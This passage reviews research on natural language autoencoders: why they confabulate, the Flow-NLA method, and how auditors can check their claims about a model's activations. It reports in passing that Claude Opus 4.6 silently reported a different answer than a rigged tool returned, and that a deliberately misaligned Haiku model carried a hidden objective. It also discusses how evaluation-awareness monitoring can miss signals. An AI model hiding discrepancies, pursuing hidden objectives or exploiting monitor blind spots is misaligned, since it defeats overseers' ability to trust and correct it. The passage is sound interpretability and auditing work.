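Lek and colleagues reran the released training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text up to the point where the activation was taken. The team reports that FVE and a "confabulation index" were strongly correlated over training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

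These correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than the index's name suggests. The index averages the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and repetition, each relative to its level after the warm start. Judging from the reported changes, writing defects roughly doubled or more, while the share of unsupported claims grew by about a sixth at most, so the index mostly tracks worse writing. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will also correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

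The "flat" and "rising" findings therefore disagree less than they first appear to, especially since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily. The remaining difference could come from the target models, the judges or the warm-start summaries, which Lek and colleagues took from a Qwen model instead of Claude.

Much of the confabulation was present before reinforcement learning began, which matters more for explaining its origin than the later increase does. In Lek and colleagues' reruns, the unsupported share of claims rose by no more than about 11 points, ending between 78 and 84 percent, so roughly two-thirds or more of the claims must already have been unsupported after the warm start. In the initialisation study, the average truth score at that stage was only 21 percent.

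The warm start rewards a verbalizer for inventing details. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text breaks off mid-title at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary of the text mentions arrests on November 15, 1519 and quotes two section headings. The activation at "Jos" may not contain the date, but the verbalizer's loss still falls if it gives a high probability to the kind of date that usually appears in such summaries. As with oracles, no reference text trains the verbalizer to leave out what it can't read from the activation.

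Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think reinforcement learning is less likely to encourage confabulation directly, because the confabulation rate stayed flat. They also list the verbalizer's "excessive expressivity" as a limitation, since a full language model can make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. Lek and colleagues' results are consistent with reinforcement learning also contributing to confabulation, but less than the warm start does.

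### Unsupported claims in useful explanations

Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge that saw only the explanation had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they occupy | True continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
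| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

An explanation can be mostly false and still identify the text. If the nine wrong continuations come from unrelated documents, a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one, so the test in the last column would be easy to pass.

The hard-negative comparison, which uses explanations of closely matched texts, is more demanding. The separation rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. On a typical question, the judge was at first two to three times as likely to give the right answer with the text's own explanation as with the other text's, and later three to eleven times as likely. The explanations therefore came to contain more information about the particular text, while their literal claims became slightly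 less accurate.

One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how a description can contradict the source text yet still reflect information in the activation. The source text is "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA correctly conveyed that the text gives someone's real name, but then offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, and the judge counted them as contradicted by the source. But the last two surnames end much like "Grizzell". The activation may have contained part of the name's spelling or sound, which the verbalizer could express only by guessing complete names, though one example can't establish this.

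The measure also leaves out the claims an auditor may care about most, which are predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation. Lek and colleagues excluded these because such claims can't be checked against the source text. But a prediction can be worded as a description, as in the "rabbit" explanation, and the judge would probably mark it as contradicted.

Conversely, a claim that the source supports may come from the verbalizer's prior instead of the activation.

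### What survives from the warm start

The initialisation study, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much an NLA inherits from its first summaries. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changed only the instructions Claude followed when writing the summaries.

In one version, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. After 100 steps, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6 percent did. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on explanations, because words about Carthage took space from words that helped the reconstructor.

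The third version had Claude write summaries that were related to the text but false. In one, about an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. A judge then scored the trained NLAs' claims for plausibility, meaning whether they were true of the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
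| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended with almost the same reconstruction accuracy as the ordinary one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap in FVE but did little to make the claims true.

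One possible reason is that a few true details accounted for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when Claude had to invent everything else, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other possibility is that the false claims followed a pattern the reconstructor could learn, as in the example with France and Germany. Given a passage about exercise machines, the NLA described a book about exercise for rehabilitation, which is false but still reveals the topic.

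In the Carthage results, reinforcement learning removed phrases that had little to do with the activation. It would not necessarily remove a bias from the warm start that helps reconstruction. Suppose Claude's summaries had described every exam-like passage as "an AI evaluation". The phrase would then help the reconstructor identify exam-like activations, so the reward would not favour removing it, even if the target never represented itself as being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce "unknown biases". They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, but didn't study the effect carefully.

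The initialisation study used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own configuration, so its percentages may not carry over to larger NLAs. Other results give some support to its broader point that FVE is a poor guide to truth. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are true much more often than those of the study's NLAs, although its FVE is lower, at about 0.61. In tests of whether NLAs can reveal hidden reasoning in Gemma and Llama models, real explanations didn't reconstruct activations better than text that someone could have made up from the problem and the model's answer.

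### Information that point reconstruction can't reward

Lek and colleagues identify a separate weakness in the objective: it can fail to reward an explanation for true information. An explanation z is usually compatible with many activations. Let H be one of these, chosen at random, and let μ be their average. The reconstructor has to commit to a single vector u. Both H and u have length 1, so

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 H·u = 2 − 2 H·u

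Averaging over all the activations compatible with z gives 2 − 2 μ·u. For a vector of length 1, μ·u is greatest when u points in the same direction as μ, and its value is then ‖μ‖. The lowest possible average error is therefore

2 − 2‖μ‖

If the explanation z fits only one activation, the average μ of the compatible activations has length 1 and the error can reach zero. If the compatible activations cancel out, μ is zero and the error is 2, whatever the reconstructor does. The explanation affects the best achievable error only through μ.

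In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). With no explanation, the average is zero and the best error is 2. A truthful explanation of "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left still average to zero, so the best error remains 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

The information becomes useful if the reconstructor also gets a noisy view of the activation. Suppose the true direction is right, (1, 0), and noise shifts the observed point to (0.55, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate. The point is almost as close to "up" as to "right":

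| Direction | Probability without an explanation | Probability given "horizontal" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 96% |
| Up | 44% | 0% |
| Left | 2% | 4% |
| Down | 3% | 0% |

Without the explanation, the best estimate is the weighted average of the four directions, about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the explanation, the estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.008. The same true statement did not reduce the error in the earlier case.

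### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues built this idea into a method called Flow-NLA. It keeps the NLA's verbalizer but replaces the reconstructor's task. Instead of producing an activation from text alone, the reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation:

x_λ = a·x + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1 and λ = ln(a²/b²)

Here x is the activation after a fixed rescaling, ε is random noise, and λ measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The reconstructor estimates the noise, ε̂, and the verbalizer's reward adds up the errors across noise levels:

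R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8

An explanation scores higher if it helps the reconstructor separate the activation from the noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

The middle of the noise range matters most for ranking explanations. If the copy is nearly clean, it already reveals the activation, so every explanation scores about the same. If it is pure noise, the task reduces to ordinary reconstruction. In training, about 96 percent of the variation used to rank competing explanations came from λ between −4 and 4.

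Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported or contradicted claims than the standard method on all three models:

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Writing defects also fell, for example from 1.50 to 0.75 per explanation for Apertus. The explanations remained about as useful as those from the reruns. Accuracy at classifying the source text and picking its continuation stayed within one percentage point. But when the judge had to predict whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, the score rose by 2.4 points for Gemma and fell by 2.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Apertus.

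Even with Flow-NLA, most claims were unsupported. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the method mainly prevented the increase that ordinary reconstruction training brings. It did much less to reduce the confabulation the verbalizer had already learned.

The mathematics shows that the standard objective can leave true information unrewarded. It doesn't show that the objective rewards false information, so it doesn't explain why unsupported claims became less common. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward may also favour unsupported wording. The decrease may have occurred because a verbalizer with more ways to earn reward depends less on near-miss details, or because Flow-NLA moved the verbalizer less far from its warm start. Comparing the two methods at the same distance from the warm start, over several training runs each,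 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rewarding agreement with the text

A more direct remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. The preliminary experiment with Qwen3.6-27B added a fact-checking score to the reconstruction reward. The score is the share of names, numbers and similar details in an explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" is in the text, it scores 0.5.

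Over 800 further training steps, the average score on new texts rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. If this result holds up, false details aren't necessary for good reconstruction, at least at this modest FVE. True details could have conveyed the same information, but the original reward did not favor them.

The result comes from an informal report on one model, and the training rewarded the same score that rose. A verbalizer can raise that score without becoming more truthful overall, by mentioning only the names it is likely to get right or by putting a correct name in a false sentence. The check looks for exact matches, so "Bob lent Alice a book" would pass for a text in which Alice lent the book to Bob.

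Rewarding agreement with the text also favours text inversion, because the surest way to score well is to recover words from the input and repeat them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already saw their NLAs quote some sentences from the input, although the 500-token limit prevents a verbalizer from copying a long context in full. Lek and colleagues decided against supervision from the source text because it would bias explanations away from information that only the activation can provide.

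In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, the NLA's most useful explanations named an Oxford study, which a prompt for an omelette recipe wouldn't mention. A fact-checking reward would have counted "Oxford" as an error. If the reward checked only claims about the input, it would spare some statements about the model's thinking, but it would still penalize the "rabbit" explanation, which presented a planned word as the last word of the text.

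## How can an auditor check a verbalizer's claim?

An auditor can check a claim about the input by reading the input. If an NLA's explanation mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", a search shows whether the text contains it. An auditor can't check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested in the same way, because there is no record of the model's beliefs to compare it with. Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs may invent details about a model's reasoning, just as they do about texts, and that these are harder to catch.

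An auditor can check a claim only indirectly, through patterns in the verbalizer's explanations, another interpretability method, or an experiment on the target model. In each case, the auditor needs to ask whether the same evidence would have appeared if the verbalizer had taken the claim from its prior.

### Themes, repetition and deletion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish true claims from false ones. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation, compare them with the text and rate how specific they were.

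Claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were right more often than claims that named people or quoted phrases. But broad claims are easier to get right because they are true of more texts. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measures how informative a claim is by −ln μ, where μ is the share of activations for which the claim is true. A claim that is true of 95 percent of activations scores 0.05 nats, and one that is true of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2. A verbalizer that relied on its prior could be right about "formal prose" most of the time, so an auditor should compare the accuracy of a claim about a theme with how often the same claim would be true of similar texts.

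True claims also recurred more often. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim made at the final token. Repetition is good evidence against a random invention, which is unlikely to come up twice, but weak evidence against a stable prior. Suppose an NLA names the same chronicle in 60 percent of its explanations of texts on Korean history, whether or not the text cites it. The chronicle would appear in about six of the ten explanations because of the theme and the NLA's habit alone. An auditor could detect this habit by counting how often the chronicle appears in explanations of other texts on Korean history that don't cite it.

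Relying on repetition can also lead an auditor to discard true claims about brief events. A model may represent a problem at only one token, in which case only one explanation would mention it.

The deletion test is too noisy to verify individual claims, although removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. A stock phrase that appears in every explanation should fail the test because it carries no information the reconstructor can use, but a false detail that the verbalizer always adds to a particular theme could pass because it helps the reconstructor identify that theme.

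Denamganaï tested whether a reconstructor can check claims, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each explanation into a vector, and the explanation whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The NLA's own explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. Against versions of itself with one altered claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it won 60 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent).

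That 60 percent may underestimate the reconstructor, because the test treats the NLA's original explanation as true. Lek and colleagues found that the text didn't support about 93 percent of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for this model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, in which case even a perfect checker would have no reason to prefer the original.

The reconstructed activation typically differed from the true one by an angle of 22 degrees. Altering one claim in the description increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly paraphrasing the description without changing any claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. An auditor who relied on reconstruction error would therefore penalise harmless rewording about 30 times as much as a changed claim.

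These tests cover only claims about the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example of a claim the tests don't cover. An explanation might include the claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, so the score could be just as high even if the stated purpose were wrong.

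### Agreement with another method

In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

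Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributed to a particular output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, before the tool had returned anything. This feature influenced the model's final answer more than the feature for the tool's "92" did.

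The NLA's descriptive tendencies don't affect the graph, so a shared prior probably doesn't explain why the two agree. But the graph supports only the claim that the model calculated the answer early and used it. It doesn't test the explanations' references to deception. Those references appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

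The researchers ran two other checks in the language-switching case. The NLA had described the user as Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for the switch. They also suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

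A correct diagnosis doesn't necessarily show that the NLA read it from the activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether a language model could guess the causes in four of the NLA case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the study's four authors had also worked on NLAs. They asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each:

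| Behaviour and reported cause | Opus 4.1: first guess / top three | Opus 4.5: first guess / top three |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian; mismatched training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores the tool's result; had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyme; planned the word in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer against its own reasoning; memorised a mislabelled problem | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

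The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. The NLA also had less information, since it received one activation at a time, sometimes from before the behaviour occurred. Even so, a language model's prior was enough to suggest all four causes, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the follow-up checks.

### What a successful steering test establishes

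In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model with Δ, the reconstruction of the edited "mouse" explanation minus that of the original "rabbit" one. They changed the activation h at the line break to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. From α = 0.5 upwards, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", although the researchers put the overall success rate at only about half.

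The result shows that a vector built from the edit can change the rhyme from that position, but not that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit". At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, so it might make even a model with no plan write "mouse". Removing the "rabbit" content without adding another animal would test the original claim better. If the model then wrote "rabbit" less often, and the same change had little effect on couplets with other rhymes, the original activation would be more likely to have contained the plan.

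A successful test also provides little evidence about the rest of the explanation. The invented line about a white jacket appeared in both the original and the edited version, so subtracting one reconstruction from the other largely cancelled its contribution. The steering could work just as well despite that false claim.

In the reward experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" led to more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that preceded the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. On their view, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't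 reproduce it through the public version of the model.

A failed steering test doesn't refute the description either. The plan might be at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor might have lost the part of the activation that matters. A more accurate reconstruction won't always keep that part. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately didn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better.

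### Checking claims about evaluation awareness

To measure whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript of the model's responses. They counted a transcript as "aware" if a grader model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader model agreed with them 97 percent of the time.

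The model's true belief is unobservable, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction under three manipulations:

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare 16 evaluations with ordinary use | Over 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 evaluations, 7 of which had no spoken awareness at all |
| Steer the model towards or away from the idea of a test | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
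| Rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within noise |

The grader flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use, or 4 percent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A rate slightly above 5 percent is therefore weak evidence of awareness. Anthropic reports clearer differences elsewhere, with 26 percent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 percent for ordinary chats on claude.ai.

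The researchers warn that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't give the model's degree of belief. One reason is that the percentage depends on how many tokens they sample. If each explanation independently has a 0.6 percent chance of mentioning a test, the measure flags 6 percent of transcripts with 10 tokens sampled from each, 26 percent with 50 and 95 percent with 500. The measure can also miss awareness stated in the model's output. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate of explicit statements, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell in the short passage containing the statement.

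The manipulations also don't establish what the NLA detects. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change just as a belief would. The two flagged coding transcripts illustrate the problem, since a conversation about designing evaluations can lead to mentions of tests even if the model doesn't think it is taking one.

Steering is the best evidence that the NLA responds to the model's state as well as to the prompt, because it changed the activations while the prompt stayed the same. But the steering vector came from comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with one that didn't. The experiment therefore shows that the NLA can report the idea of a test when someone adds it to the activations, but not that the unsteered model believed it was being tested.

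### Does an explanation help predict behaviour?

A correct account of why a model did something should help an auditor predict what it would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked about a short piece of code, and 26 of its 30 replies gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake, so the original names had evidently caused it.

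Each test item describes an edit to a prompt and asks whether it would substantially change how often the model shows a certain behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers gave the transcript to a predictor model, which in some runs could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. These are the AUCs on 1,294 items:

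| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools did change individual answers. In one case, the NLA's descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of a code fragment and would give it even without the surrounding context. In another, Gemma had copied the name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

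To understand why the NLA didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined its explanations for 479 edits that did change Gemma's behaviour. The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three edits, or 0.6 percent. Weaker hints of a causal link were more common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

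The descriptions may still have been accurate, since an NLA can describe an activation correctly without giving an auditor new information about the cause of a behaviour. The tools may also still be useful for audits. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data of the deliberately misaligned Haiku model found its hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA, compared with under 3 percent without one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted objective is easier to notice because it appears in the explanations but not in the prompt. In their benchmark, the cause was usually something in the prompt, and the auditor had to work out which part mattered.

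### A procedure for checking one claim

Suppose an NLA's explanation says that a model believes it is taking a test. An auditor could check the claim as follows:

1. Write it as a single statement, and decide whether it concerns the text, the content of the activation or the cause of a behaviour. If it concerns only the text, check the text and stop.
2. List other explanations for the NLA's words. The prompt may simply look like an exam, or the NLA may mention tests whenever it encounters a multiple-choice question.
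3. Measure how often the claim appears without the right activation, using ablation and shuffle controls. Also ask a model that has only the transcript what it would guess.
4. Count how often the claim recurs at nearby tokens, and compare that with a similar transcript for which it should be false.
5. Choose an experiment for which the competing explanations predict different results, and write down the predictions first. For example, keep the exam format but add convincing evidence that a real student needs help with homework. If the NLA is detecting a belief, mentions of a test should become less frequent. If it is detecting the format, they should not.
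6. Test whether the supposed belief affects behaviour, by editing the prompt or steering the model. Include a random vector of the same length as a control for steering.
7. Keep only the part of the claim that the results support. If mentions of a test disappear only when the exam format does, report that the activation reflects the format, not that the model believes it is taking a test.
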